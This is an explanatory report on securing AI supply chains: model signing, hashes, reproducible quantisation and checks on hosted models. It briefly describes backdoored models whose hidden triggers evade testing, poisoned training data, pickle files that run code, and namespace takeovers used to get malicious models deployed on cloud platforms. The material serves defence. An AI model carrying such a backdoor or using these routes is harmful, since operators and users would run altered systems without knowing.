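# Tracing and Patching AI Models and Training Data in Operators' Supply Chains

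## What is an AI supply chain, and what do its operators need to trace and patch?

An AI supply chain consists of the data, models, software and services that go into a working AI system, along with the people and organisations who make them. Organisations that use AI seldom make all of these themselves. More often, a company downloads a model that someone else trained, runs it with free software, and rents a stronger model over the internet for difficult work. An operator is an organisation that deploys or maintains such a system, whether or not it made the model. A supplier is anyone who provides the operator with a model, a dataset, software or a hosted AI service.

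Operators need to trace each of these parts, which means knowing where it came from and whether anyone has altered it since. When someone finds a flaw in a part, operators also need to patch it, which means finding every system that contains the part and replacing it with a corrected version. Software engineers have a fairly settled routine for both. Much of it carries over to AI, but it is hard to apply to the model itself.

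The amount of software alone is large. In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) built a reference system from 48 open-source projects, each with documented production use. Those projects directly depend on 4,664 packages. Counting the packages' own dependencies brings the total to 11,508 packages and about 392 million lines of code, with nearly four lines of dependency code for every line in the 48 projects. A hospital or bank would probably run fewer such projects, but the count leaves out models and datasets.

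### From raw data to an application

The chain begins with raw data such as web pages, purchased feeds or a company's own records. People and programs turn this data into a dataset by removing duplicates, filtering out unwanted material and sometimes attaching labels. The sources can change without warning. For example, a data vendor may change how it cleans its records, which then alters the next version of the dataset.

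The next step is to train a model, which is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour is determined by numbers called weights. A training program repeatedly runs examples from the dataset through the model, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Training on a broad dataset produces a base model, which others can adapt. Only a small number of organisations can afford this step. Some of them publish the weights for anyone to download, and such models are usually called open-weight.

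Fine-tuning means training a base model further on a smaller, specialised dataset. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes two firms that fine-tuned OpenAI's models on their own legal data, with OpenAI supplying both the base model and the computers. Fine-tuning can change all the weights and produce a complete new model. It can also leave the base unchanged and train a small add-on, called an adapter, which works reliably only with the exact base it came from. A fine-tuned model is one kind of derivative, a model built from another model. Developers can also make a derivative by training a small model to imitate a large one, or by averaging the weights of several models, in which case the derivative has several parents.

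Many operators then want a smaller file. Quantisation stores the weights with fewer bits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. In the common format that Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, describe, the weights sit in small blocks. Each block has a scale *s*, and each weight in it has a short whole-number code *q*. The software recovers the weight as roughly

*w* ≈ *s* × *q*

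With a scale of 0.02, for example, an original weight of 0.057 gets the code 3 and is restored as 0.06. (Some versions of the format also store an offset for each block.) A 4-bit code has only sixteen possible values, so nearly every weight changes slightly. A model with 8 billion weights takes about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and a little over 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. The resulting file behaves slightly differently from the original, but people often still call it by the original's name.

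Serving software loads the weights into memory, passes requests to the model and returns its output. The application around it adds written instructions to the model, documents for the model to consult, and filters that may block or rewrite an answer. Users interact with the whole system, which can behave quite differently from the model alone. With a hosted model, the supplier keeps the weights and serving software on its own machines, and the operator only sends requests and receives answers.

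Writers divide this chain in various ways, though the choice makes little difference. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) lists four components: libraries, datasets, models and applications. NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, which cyber security agencies in several countries issued jointly, adds hardware and third-party services.

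### Who does what

*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025), from the European standards body ETSI, sets out the main roles and the security requirements for each. Developers are the businesses, organisations or individuals responsible for creating or adapting an AI model or system. System operators are responsible for deploying a model and system within their infrastructure, or for maintaining them. The term includes firms that do this for others under contract. Data custodians control data permissions and integrity, or set the policies for how data is used. One firm can hold several roles. For example, a company that builds a model and deploys it in its own offices is both a developer and a system operator.

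A hypothetical hospital group illustrates the roles. It wants help drafting summaries of clinical notes, so it runs a 4-bit quantised copy of a medical model on its own machines and sends harder queries to a hosted model.

| Part | Maker | What the hospital group has |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight base model | An AI company | Nothing directly |
| Fine-tune of that base for medical text | A software vendor | Nothing directly |
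| 4-bit copy of the fine-tune | A volunteer | The weights file it runs |
| Serving software | An open-source project | Program code |
| Hosted model for harder queries | Another AI company | Answers over the network |
| Instructions, filters and patient records | The hospital group | Everything |

The hospital group is a system operator and also the data custodian for its patient records. If it fine-tuned the model on its own notes, it would become a developer as well. The volunteer is already a developer under ETSI's definition, because adapting a model is enough, but has no contract with the hospital group and may never have heard of it.

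Liu and Tsai report that people who run models on their own machines typically use a quantised copy instead of the original maker's full-precision weights, and that a third party usually made that copy. They sampled the most-downloaded repositories in one popular format for quantised models, and the 198 that contained usable files came from 61 publishers.

### The routine in ordinary software

Software security starts from an inventory, usually a software bill of materials (SBOM), which is a machine-readable list of the components in a product. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), an industry specification for protecting software supply chains, compares the SBOM to the ingredient label on a packet of food.

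A list helps only if the operator can match its entries to actual files. Engineers do this with a hash, a short value that a standard function computes from a file's contents. The same file always gives the same hash, and according to the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, changing a single bit gives a completely different one. A technician can therefore check a download of several gigabytes by comparing its hash with the one the maker published.

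A published hash doesn't help much against an attacker who controls the download page, because that attacker can replace the hash along with the file. Signatures address this problem. The maker keeps a secret key, publishes a matching public key, and signs the hash with the secret key. Anyone with the public key can then check that the holder of the secret key approved exactly that hash. *Sentry* (2025), a paper on authenticating machine-learning files, explains that Sigstore, a framework for signing software, hashes the content first and then signs the hash. According to NIST's *digital signature* entry, a properly implemented signature gives assurance of who signed and that the data is intact, and makes it hard for the signer to deny having signed.

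A signature on a finished program doesn't show what went into it. Programmers write readable source code, and a build tool turns it into the file that computers run. In the SolarWinds attack, intruders got into the company's build platform and added malicious behaviour during each build, which no review of the source code would have caught. SLSA calls for a build record that lists who built the software, by what process and from what inputs. This record is a kind of attestation, a signed statement about a file or other artifact. SLSA grades the records by build level. At the lowest level, a record need only exist, and anyone could forge it. At the next level, a hosted build platform generates and signs the record. At the highest current level, the platform must also keep the signing key out of reach of the build steps that its users control.

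All this prepares operators to respond when someone finds a flaw. The CVE Program, an international effort to catalogue vulnerabilities, gives the flaw a public identifier. The program's *Terminology* page defines a CVE ID as a unique code for one specific vulnerability, which lets different parties know that they are talking about the same thing. For instance, CVE-2021-44228 is a flaw in Log4j, software that many programs use to keep logs. The supplier of the affected software writes a patch, a change that removes or reduces the flaw, and releases a new version. Operators search their inventories for the affected versions, download the new one, check its hash and signature, and install it.

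### Integrity, provenance and safety

Operators who apply this routine to models need to distinguish integrity, provenance and safety, because a model can have any one of these without the other two. Integrity means that nobody has altered a file since a stated time. Provenance is the record of where the file came from and how it was made. Safety here means that the model behaves well in use.

If the volunteer signs the 4-bit copy and the hospital group checks the signature, the group can confirm that the file came from the volunteer, but not that the volunteer made it from the vendor's model. Liu and Tsai point out that a dishonest volunteer can validly sign a copy containing a backdoor (hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present). NCSC New Zealand similarly warns that hashes and signatures let users check a dataset against the published source, but can't reveal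 changes made before publication.

Provenance has its own limits. The vendor might publish a full and truthful account of its training run, but if someone has swapped the file on its way to the hospital group, the account describes a different file. A truthful account also doesn't guarantee that the model is good. SLSA's specification expressly excludes code quality and producers who intend to make malicious software. Cesarano and Monperrus raise the worse possibility that an attacker who takes over a legitimate training cluster can produce a model with a backdoor, and every attestation about that model will still pass its checks.

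An operator also can't infer from a model's good behaviour that it is documented or unaltered. The volunteer's copy might work perfectly well with no records. Flipping the last bit of a single weight would change the hash completely but most likely leave the model's answers the same. Good test results are also weaker evidence of safety than they seem, because testers will see a backdoor's effect only if they happen to include its trigger.

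### Code, weights and data

An operator may need to patch any of three things, of which code is the most familiar. LiteLLM, for example, is a tool that many AI applications use to send requests to models. In early 2026, attackers used a compromised dependency in its build pipeline to publish a release that stole passwords and keys. The remedy is the same as for ordinary software, which is to withdraw the release, publish a clean one and replace the stolen keys.

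Model files can carry code too. Some use pickle, a Python format that can run commands as soon as a program loads the file. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) traced a small model for judging the sentiment of text that a security database had flagged for this reason. The model had more than 655,000 downloads, and they found references to it in 449 code repositories, 82 public applications running it, and 24 other models fine-tuned from it, some of which used the same risky format. The flag does not prove that anyone planted an attack, but if someone had, the maker could not have reached all those users by correcting the original file.

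Data needs patching when it turns out to be wrong, illegal or poisoned, meaning someone planted material in it to make models misbehave. The effect of a correction depends on how the data is used. If the hospital group's system looks up drug guidelines in a collection of documents, staff can replace a bad document and the next answer will draw on the new one. But correcting a training dataset does not change models already trained on it.

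The software routine is hardest to apply to model weights. Cesarano and Monperrus distinguish symbolic artifacts, such as programs and configuration files, from trained ones. An engineer can work out what a program will do by reading it, but nobody can do that with a file of several billion numbers that has no readable source. The nearest counterpart to source code is the training data together with the training code, and suppliers often keep both private. Even a supplier who retrains with both will get somewhat different weights.

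A programmer can fix a wrong dose in a program by changing only that number, but a model's tendency to give a wrong dose is spread over many weights that also serve other purposes. Changing those weights to fix the dose may disturb something unrelated. A supplier who discovers a bad document in the training data also can't look up its contribution and subtract it, because there is no exact record of what each training example did. Each example changes a great many weights by tiny amounts, later examples change the same weights again, and the finished file holds only the sum.

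An ordinary SBOM may be an incomplete inventory of an AI system. Courtenay Ngo of Microsoft notes in a post for the software-security group SAFECode that it may omit the training data, the pre-trained weights and the configuration, and that for a closed model the operator may learn only the vendor's name, a version and a file hash. With a hosted model, the operator has no file to hash, and the supplier can change the model without notice. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a test on recognising prime numbers in which GPT-4 scored 84% at first and 51% three months later. The drop shows that the model's behaviour changed, not necessarily that it lost ability, but an operator that had built its checks around the old behaviour would have had no earlier version to go back to.

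Suppose the hospital group's local model starts giving a wrong dose for a children's medicine. The cause might lie in the web pages behind the base model, in the vendor's medical texts, in the rounding that produced the 4-bit copy, or in the group's own instructions to the model. If it lies in the vendor's texts, the vendor has to train a corrected model, the volunteer has to notice and quantise it, and the hospital group has to learn that the new copy exists. The volunteer is under no obligation to do anything, and retraining and quantising each produce a new file with a new hash.

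## How can an operator check that a model file is the one its maker released?

An attacker can interfere when an operator downloads a corrected model, even without access to the maker's computers. The simplest attacks exploit the file format or the name under which a site lists the model. The main defence is a signature that covers every file in the model. This defence and most of these attacks were carried over from ordinary software.

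### Files that run code

A pickle file can run commands when it is loaded because it is a list of instructions for rebuilding Python objects. One kind of instruction makes Python call a named function with given arguments. Legitimate files use it to rebuild arrays of weights, but an attacker can use it to call a function that runs commands on the operator's machine. The model may still work normally, so the operator may not notice the attack.

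Safetensors, a newer format, has no such instructions. The file starts with a header that lists the name, shape and position of each block of numbers, and the rest of the file is the numbers. The security blog Hive Security says the format is designed so that it can't run code, and advises extra scrutiny for any model that comes without a safetensors version. For operators who have to load a pickle file, PyTorch, a common library for running models, has a weights-only mode that blocks most function calls.

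The safetensors format only makes loading safer. A safetensors file can still contain backdoored weights, and some models come with Python scripts that the loading library runs if the user allows it.

### Names that change hands

Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models, identifies each model by an account name and a model name, such as DentalAI/toothfAIry. Many programs fetch models by that name alone. An attacker can abuse this by registering an account whose name resembles a known organisation's, or matches it exactly if the organisation has no account yet. Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* describes this attack on Hugging Face and notes that attackers had already used it on PyPI and npm, the main package sites for Python and JavaScript.

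An attacker can also take over a name that a genuine maker once used. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), from Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, showed how. When an organisation deletes its Hugging Face account, anyone can register the account name. The attacker registers it, creates a model with the old model's name, and uploads malicious files. Every program that still downloads the model by its old name then gets the attacker's model.

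When a maker simply deletes its account, downloads fail until an attacker registers the account's name, so an operator has some chance of noticing. But if DentalAI first transfers its models to a company that has bought it, Hugging Face redirects requests for the old names to the new ones, so downloads keep working. If DentalAI then deletes its empty account and an attacker registers that name, the attacker's model takes priority over the redirect, and the operator's unchanged code downloads it with no outage.

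Saraf and Balassiano tried the attack on two cloud platforms. Google's Vertex AI still listed several models as verified for deployment after their authors had deleted their accounts. The researchers registered one of the deleted account names and uploaded a model that opened a connection back to their own servers. When Vertex AI deployed it, they gained access to the container running the model, which had limited access within Google's cloud. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where they obtained the permissions of the machine serving the model. They also found thousands of open-source code repositories that referred to names an attacker could claim. Google now scans daily for orphaned models and blocks their deployment, but Saraf and Balassiano consider the underlying problem unsolved.

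The main advice to operators is version pinning, which means fixing the system to one exact version of a component. Hugging Face stores each model as a Git repository, and Git gives every saved version an identifier computed from its contents. If an attacker's repository has taken over the name DentalAI/toothfAIry, a program that requests the pinned version by its identifier will get an error instead of the attacker's files. For sensitive systems, the advice is to scan and check the model, then copy it to storage that the operator controls.

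*Signing is for the bad days* (Nesbitt, 2026) points out that a pinned hash shows that the bytes haven't changed since someone pinned them, but not that they were ever the right bytes. To check that they were, the operator needs evidence from the maker.

### Signing a whole model

A large model usually comes as a folder, with the weights split across several files called shards, plus configuration files and a tokenizer, which turns text into the numbers the model processes. Signing each file separately is risky because someone could combine validly signed files that don't belong together, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out. Packing everything into one signed archive avoids that, but then even a small edit requires signing and distributing the whole archive again, and a user who needs only some of the files has to download and check them all.

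OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a format from the Open Source Security Foundation, signs a list of files instead. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first stable version of the signing tool in April 2025, and *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) set out the format that June. The process with Sigstore, the tool's default, is as follows.

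1. The tool computes a hash of every file in the model folder.
2. It writes the file names and hashes into a list called a manifest.
3. It puts the manifest into a statement in a standard format called in-toto, which other supply-chain tools can also read.
4. The signer logs in through an identity provider such as GitHub or Google. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a certificate that ties a newly made key to that identity for about ten minutes.
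5. The tool signs the statement with the key and discards the key.
6. Sigstore records the signing in a public log. The tool saves the statement, signature, certificate and proof of the log entry together in one small file, which the maker publishes beside the model.

In symbols, if the model has *n* files, the manifest is

*M* = {(name₁, *h*₁), …, (nameₙ, *h*ₙ)}, where *h*ᵢ = hash(fileᵢ)

and the signature covers *M*. The operator's tool accepts the model only if the signature on *M* is valid, the certificate names the expected signer, the log shows that the signing took place while the certificate was valid, and every hash recomputed from the downloaded files equals the one in *M*.

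Suppose the volunteer who made the hospital group's 4-bit copy had split it into three shards and signed the folder. The group recorded the volunteer's identity when it first approved the model, so it knows which identity to expect. An attacker who controls the download site then replaces the second shard. The outcome depends on what else the attacker changes.

| What the attacker does | Signature on manifest | Signer's identity | File hashes |
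|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps shard 2 | Valid | Correct | Shard 2 fails |
| Swaps shard 2 and edits its hash in the manifest | Fails | – | – |
| Swaps shard 2, edits the manifest and signs it from another account | Valid | Fails | Match |
| Replaces the whole folder with an older release by the volunteer | Valid | Correct | Match |

The first three attacks fail. In Red Hat's demonstration, deleting one configuration file from a signed IBM model made verification stop with a "Signature mismatch" error.

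The last attack succeeds because the older release is genuine. An attacker could use this to keep an operator on a version with a known flaw. The hospital group therefore also has to know which version it should be getting, for instance from the maker's announcement of the fix.

Signing and checking also have to happen at the right time. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends signing a model as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter it before publication. It recommends that operators check the model right after downloading it and ideally again just before loading it into memory. If the hospital group checks the folder on Monday and loads it from a shared disk on Friday, anyone with access to the disk has had four days to change it.

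### Short-lived certificates and long-lived keys

OMS also works with ordinary long-lived keys, which many companies already have. These keys don't depend on an outside service, and an operator can check signatures with only the public key. But the maker has to guard the secret key for years. A thief who copies it can sign malicious models in the maker's name until someone notices and every operator stops trusting the key.

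Sigstore uses no long-lived signing key that an attacker could steal. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends that the training system automatically obtain a certificate for each model it signs. The public log, which is meant to stop a rogue insider from releasing models under the company's name, only makes such a release visible, so the company has to watch the log for signings it didn't authorise.

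Anyone who controls the maker's login, or the automated workflow that signs for the maker, can get a valid certificate without stealing a key. Name takeovers are also possible here. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports that npm tightened its rules because it had tied permission to publish to a code repository's name instead of its permanent ID number. An operator that trusts a signer by name should therefore ask who could acquire that name later.

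The ten-minute limit also depends on the signing software being correct. On 3 December 2026, Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* disclosed a flaw that let an attacker with one stolen login token go on forging signatures indefinitely. The flaw involved Ed25519, a signature method in which the public key is a point *A* on a curve. A signature consists of a point *R* and a number *s*, and the checker tests whether

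*s* × *B* = *R* + *k* × *A*

where *B* is a fixed point and *k* is a hash that depends on the message. Sigstore accepted the curve's zero point as a public key. If *A* is zero, the last term vanishes, so the message no longer affects the result and one fixed signature passes for every file. Sigstore relies on a timestamp to show that a signature dates from the certificate's ten minutes. An attacker could get a timestamp for the fixed signature once and attach both to new files forever. Chainguard, a software security company, reported the flaw on 22 November and Sigstore's maintainers released fixes the same day. Operators still have to install them, because the faulty check may be in their own verification software.

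### Who signs, and what it costs

NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC Catalog with OMS since March 2025, and CoSAI calls the catalogue the first major model hub to do this at scale. Elsewhere, signing is mostly up to the maker. When the tool launched, Maruseac and colleagues wrote that nothing on Hugging Face or Kaggle, another sharing site, showed whether an uploaded model matched what its training team had intended. Hugging Face does let account holders sign individual changes with a key registered to their account, but anyone who re-registers an abandoned account can also register a new key. Makers can also upload an OMS signature file to Hugging Face alongside the weights, which requires no help from the site.

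Package sites have gone further by making signed records automatic. According to Nesbitt, npm has produced build records by default since July 2025 for packages that an approved workflow publishes from a supported build service. PyPI's standard publishing tool also produces attestations by default for projects that publish this way. The Sigstore team has similarly proposed having the command that saves a model at the end of training also sign it.

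The signature takes very little computation because it covers a short list. Nearly all the work is in reading and hashing the weights. A processor that hashes one gigabyte per second needs 16 seconds for a 16-gigabyte model but almost 17 minutes for a terabyte, and a company that starts hundreds of servers a day would face that delay each time. CoSAI suggests hashing files in parallel, splitting very large files into parts, and checking only the files that the operator will use. *Sentry*, the paper on authenticating machine-learning files, moves the hashing to the graphics processors that run the model and hashes the weights as they load, which was orders of magnitude faster than hashing on an ordinary processor. The hashing time hardly matters for the hospital group's 4-gigabyte file.

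### What a valid signature leaves open

Even an honest signer may not know that the model has a backdoor. CoSAI says that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. It would like makers to sign further claims, such as which data they used or how the model scored on a test. Operators would still have to take the maker's word for these claims, but a maker could not easily disown a signed claim that turned out to be false, and operators could stop trusting that maker.

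An intruder in the maker's release process can also get valid signatures. In December 2024, attackers compromised Ultralytics, whose Python package is widely used for recognising objects in images. Nesbitt recounts that the first malicious releases came from the project's own release workflow and carried valid attestations. The attackers uploaded a later batch using a stolen token that works like a password, and those releases had no attestations. An operator that required attestations would have rejected the later batch but installed the first. The attestation records later helped investigators tell which releases had come through the workflow.

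A signature also covers only the exact files its maker signed, so the medical vendor's signature would say nothing about the volunteer's quantised copy.

### Why signing schemes must be replaceable

Operators may keep a model for years, and its signature is useful only while nobody can forge it. In most current schemes, the signer picks a secret number *d* and publishes the point *Q* = *d* × *G* on an elliptic curve, where *G* is a fixed public point. Computing *Q* from *d* is easy. Anyone who could compute *d* from *Q* could sign as the maker, but this should be practically impossible.

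Cryptographers have long expected large quantum computers to break these schemes eventually. The matter became more urgent on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and said the threat to the public was not immediate. They also said that the findings don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, the replacements designed to withstand quantum computers, and that they would move their own systems to these standards in the first half of 2027. On 3 December, NIST (2026) had said it was confident in the standards and urged organisations to speed up the change aggressively.

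The widely used elliptic curve P-256 may no longer be secure, which would be a problem for model signing. Sigstore has P-256 written into most of its parts, according to Trail of Bits' *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (2026). In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), the cryptography engineer Valsorda infers from the US National Security Agency's guidance of 2 December that 256-bit elliptic curves are broken or much weaker than people thought. The guidance tells operators to look for any elliptic curve other than two larger ones, so P-256 is one of the curves to look for. Valsorda's conclusion is not an official finding, but at least one large company has acted in line with it. Hurst (2026), in *Where else does P-256 live?*, reports that from 15 March 2027 Google plans to have Chrome reject website certificates that depend on a certificate authority's P-256 key.

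Sigstore's designers originally allowed only one signing algorithm because flexibility in choosing algorithms has caused serious failures. Some login systems, for example, read the algorithm's name from the message itself, and attackers wrote "none". The security firm Trail of Bits helped Sigstore offer a choice of algorithms without that danger. Users pick from a short list of suites, each pairing a signature algorithm with a hash function, and the checker's own settings determine which suites it accepts. In a test, a private log set to accept only two stronger suites rejected a P-256 signature.

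The expected replacement is ML-DSA, one of NIST's post-quantum standards. Sigstore (2025) chose it over another standard, SLH-DSA, because ML-DSA signatures are smaller. OpenSSF's *Post Quantum Cryptography in Sigstore* (2026) gives 3,309 bytes for a mid-strength ML-DSA signature, against 70 to 72 for P-256. The extra size matters little for a model of several gigabytes, but it adds up in a public log with many entries. Changing the certificate authority, the log and every operator's checking software is harder than handling the larger signatures. Valsorda notes that signatures become secure only once the checker no longer trusts any vulnerable key, so adding a new algorithm while still accepting the old one doesn't help.

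Dropping P-256 would also invalidate existing signatures that use it. An active maker can sign again, but nobody can re-sign for a maker who has deleted the account and disappeared. Operators can prepare by verifying such models now and storing the hashes somewhere safe, because a stored hash doesn't depend on the signature scheme. ML-DSA may also need replacing eventually. It rests on mathematical structures called lattices, and in November 2026 Anthropic published a new quantum attack on related lattice problems. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a group of cryptographers found the attack far from practical against NIST's standards but expected it to improve. They advised continuing the move to post-quantum schemes and building systems in which any scheme can be replaced quickly.

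### Models behind an API

None of these checks works for a hosted model, because the operator receives answers and no file. The supplier could serve a quantised version or a different, cheaper model under the name the operator is paying for. If the weights are public, the operator can run a trusted copy, send the same prompts to both versions and compare the answers. The comparison has to be statistical, because a model's wording is usually partly random and single answers are therefore weak evidence.

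In *Model Equality Testing*, published in 2025, Gao, Liang and Guestrin compare the two sets of answers with a measure called maximum mean discrepancy:

*D*² = (average similarity within the API's answers) + (average similarity within the trusted copy's answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two sets)

If both sets come from the same model, answers are about as similar across the sets as within them, and *D*² is close to zero. With around ten answers per prompt, the test typically detected an altered model 77% of the time. In the summer of 2024, the researchers tested 31 commercial services offering four of Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed measurably from those of Meta's published weights. Quantisation, a software error or an undisclosed setting would have the same effect, so this doesn't prove cheating, but operators using those 11 services weren't getting quite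 the model they had probably tested.

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai, Shi and colleagues found that a supplier can make tests based on text alone less reliable by quantising the model or swapping it for only some requests. Comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to each word works better, but many suppliers don't reveal them. The paper also discusses secure hardware that could attest to which weights it had loaded, but this would require the supplier's cooperation. If the model's weights are secret, the operator has no trusted copy to compare against and can only repeat a fixed set of prompts over time. This may reveal that the model has changed, but not whether it was the named model to begin with.

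## Can anyone rebuild a model to confirm how it was made?

A signature identifies who released a model file, but the signer may be mistaken or lying about how they made it. For ordinary software, outsiders can check by rebuilding the file from its source and comparing the result with the released file. The same check works for some quantised models if the rebuilder has a few details that publishers usually leave out. It is rarely practical for training, so researchers have proposed several substitutes.

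### Rebuilding software

A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate bit-by-bit identical copies of the result, according to the standard definition given in *Reproducing Debian in the real world* (Levsen, 2026). If several unrelated people rebuild a program and all get the published file's hash, an attacker who tampered with the original build would have had to compromise their machines too. A rebuild on a clean machine could have exposed the SolarWinds attack, because the malicious code was not in the source.

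Producing identical bytes takes some work, mainly because build tools write incidental details into their output. Levsen, who works on the Linux distribution Debian, names timestamps as the most common cause of differences, followed by the folder in which the build ran. Developers remove these details or set them to fixed values. Reproducible Builds, the project behind this work, ran stress tests that varied the build conditions and got identical results for 33,222 packages (96.9%) in Debian 12 for ordinary PC processors.

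A newer test, closer to what an operator wants to know, uses the build details that Debian recorded for each package to try to reproduce the file that Debian actually distributes. In May 2026 this worked for 97.2% of packages in the PC version of Debian's next release. The same month, Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team* that Debian had started blocking new packages that nobody can reproduce and existing packages that stop being reproducible. In a follow-up message, Gevers said that maintainers could apply for exceptions.

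A matching rebuild does not show that the source code is safe. The rebuilders must also be independent, as SLSA's *Frequently asked questions* points out, because a flaw in software they all use could let an attacker compromise them all. A company with secret source code would have to either show it to several outsiders, which SLSA considers unacceptable in many cases, or run several separate build systems of its own, which SLSA considers probably too expensive.

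### Rebuilding a quantised copy

For models, the easiest step to repeat is quantisation, because it needs neither the training data nor a large computer. Anyone with the medical vendor's full-precision weights could quantise them again and compare the result with the hospital group's 4-bit copy. Liu and Tsai measured how often publishers disclose enough for this. They describe a quantised file *Q* as the output of a process *T* with five inputs:

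*Q* = *T*(*W*, *θ*, *C*, *M*; *E*)

- *W* is the full-precision weights.
- *θ* is the recipe, meaning the number format for each tensor (a block of weights such as one layer's).
- *C* is the calibration data, which are statistics on how much each weight matters. The quantiser gets them by running the model on sample text.
- *M* is the other components, such as the tokenizer and descriptive metadata.
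- *E* is the environment, which includes the release of the quantising software, the compiler that built it, the type of processor and the arithmetic settings.

Their measure, the Independent Verifiability Rate, is the share of files that an outsider can rebuild exactly:

IVR = (files that an outsider can rebuild bit for bit) / (files evaluated)

In August 2026 they scored one file in GGUF, the format used by the program llama.cpp, from each of their 198 popular Hugging Face repositories. A file passed only if its publisher had disclosed every input needed to rebuild it, including the environment, and none of the 198 passed.

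GGUF has no field for the build environment, so no file could pass on its metadata alone. Liu and Tsai also searched the model cards, which are publishers' descriptions of their models. Nineteen cards gave the llama.cpp release, but none gave the compiler, the processor type or the relevant arithmetic setting. The weights and calibration data were much easier to find. Both were available for 148 of the 198 files when counting weights published by the base model's maker, and for 111 if the repository itself had to contain them.

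The zero thus reflects missing records and doesn't mean the files are impossible to rebuild. To find out what was missing, Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories by one unusually open publisher, who had posted the full-precision weights and calibration data and named the software release. Using only this information and the standard presets, they reproduced only one file, which was 8-bit. After they supplied two settings that the cards left out, seven of the eight files matched exactly on a PC processor.

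One of these settings was the recipe, which sets the precision of each tensor. The cards gave only the name of a preset, such as Q4_K_M, but the publisher had stored some tensors at higher precision than the named preset uses. For one small model, the publisher's recipes reproduced all 23 quantised versions, while the standard presets reproduced none. A rebuilder can easily recover the recipe from the header of the published file.

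The other setting controls how the compiler handles a common arithmetic operation. That setting was enough for the recent files, but the eighth file came from an older llama.cpp release that compiles differently depending on the processor. Liu and Tsai tried six configurations, and the best matched only 170 of that file's 339 tensors. On an ARM processor, the type in recent Apple computers, five of the eight files matched. Two 8-bit files failed there because the software stored blocks of zeros with a different code for the same number.

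The calibration data caused another problem. Liu and Tsai recomputed it for one model from the same weights and sample text, and none of its 186 entries matched the original exactly. The typical difference was only about 0.005%, but quantising with the recomputed data changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. A publisher who wants others to be able to rebuild a quantised model therefore has to release the exact calibration file, not just a link to the sample text.

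### Why an arithmetic setting changes the weights

For each small block of weights, the quantising software tries several scales and keeps the one with the least error. To calculate the errors, it repeatedly multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Some processors can do this in one fused step and round only once. Otherwise the processor rounds after the multiplication and again after the addition.

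Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and computes 1.11 × 1.11 − 1.23. The exact product is 1.2321. If the computer rounds the product to 1.23 before subtracting, the answer is 0, but the fused step gives 0.0021. Real computers keep many more digits, so the difference is tiny, but it can still decide which scale the software picks when two candidates have almost the same error. That choice can change the codes. A weight of 0.050 gets the code 2 with a scale of 0.0201, but the code 3 with a scale of 0.0199.

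Liu and Tsai quantised the same weights with default builds of llama.cpp on an Apple computer and a PC, and got different files for three of the four formats they tested. In a 4-bit model with 1.5 billion weights, 0.22% of the weights differed, most of them very slightly. A standard measure of how well the model predicts text changed by 0.06%, which was too small to distinguish from chance.

Turning off the fused step with a single compiler option made each of the four formats come out identical on both machines. In July 2026 a contributor proposed making that option the default in llama.cpp, and the proposal was still open in September. Debian's remedy of stripping out timestamps does not help here because the differing bytes are the weights themselves.

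### What a matching rebuild proves

Signatures from the vendor and the volunteer don't show that the 4-bit copy was made from the vendor's weights, because neither signature covers the conversion. Repeating the conversion can show this, but only if every honest rebuild produces the same file. Otherwise, there is no single correct hash to compare against, and a mismatch could come from either tampering or a different processor.

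One might hope to accept small differences and reject suspicious ones. Liu and Tsai tested statistical checks of this kind and found that they could not be relied on against deliberate tampering, so their proposed scheme requires an exact match. Checking a random sample of the file is also weak when few blocks differ. If *m* of a file's *N* blocks are wrong and someone checks *k* of them at random, the chance of finding a wrong one is roughly

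1 − *e*^(−*km*/*N*)

A model with 7 billion weights has about 27 million blocks. If 100 blocks are wrong, someone would have to check roughly 800,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

In the proposed scheme, whoever quantises a model signs a list of all five inputs. Independent rebuilders repeat the work and post their results in a public log. One honest rebuilder could expose a false copy. The hospital group could then look up the result for its copy without downloading 16 gigabytes of original weights.

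A match shows only that the conversion was faithful. If the original weights contain a backdoor, a faithful conversion will not remove it, and the rebuild will still match. The rebuild will also match if the calibration data was badly chosen. Liu and Tsai tested only two model families and only quantisation on ordinary processors. Tools that quantise on graphics processors may not give identical bytes.

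### Why rebuilding stops at training

An operator who wants to trace a model further back has to ask how the maker trained the full-precision weights. Cost alone usually rules out the obvious check, which is to train the model again. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) cites estimates of $60 million to $120 million for a run like that of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which used 16,384 graphics processors.

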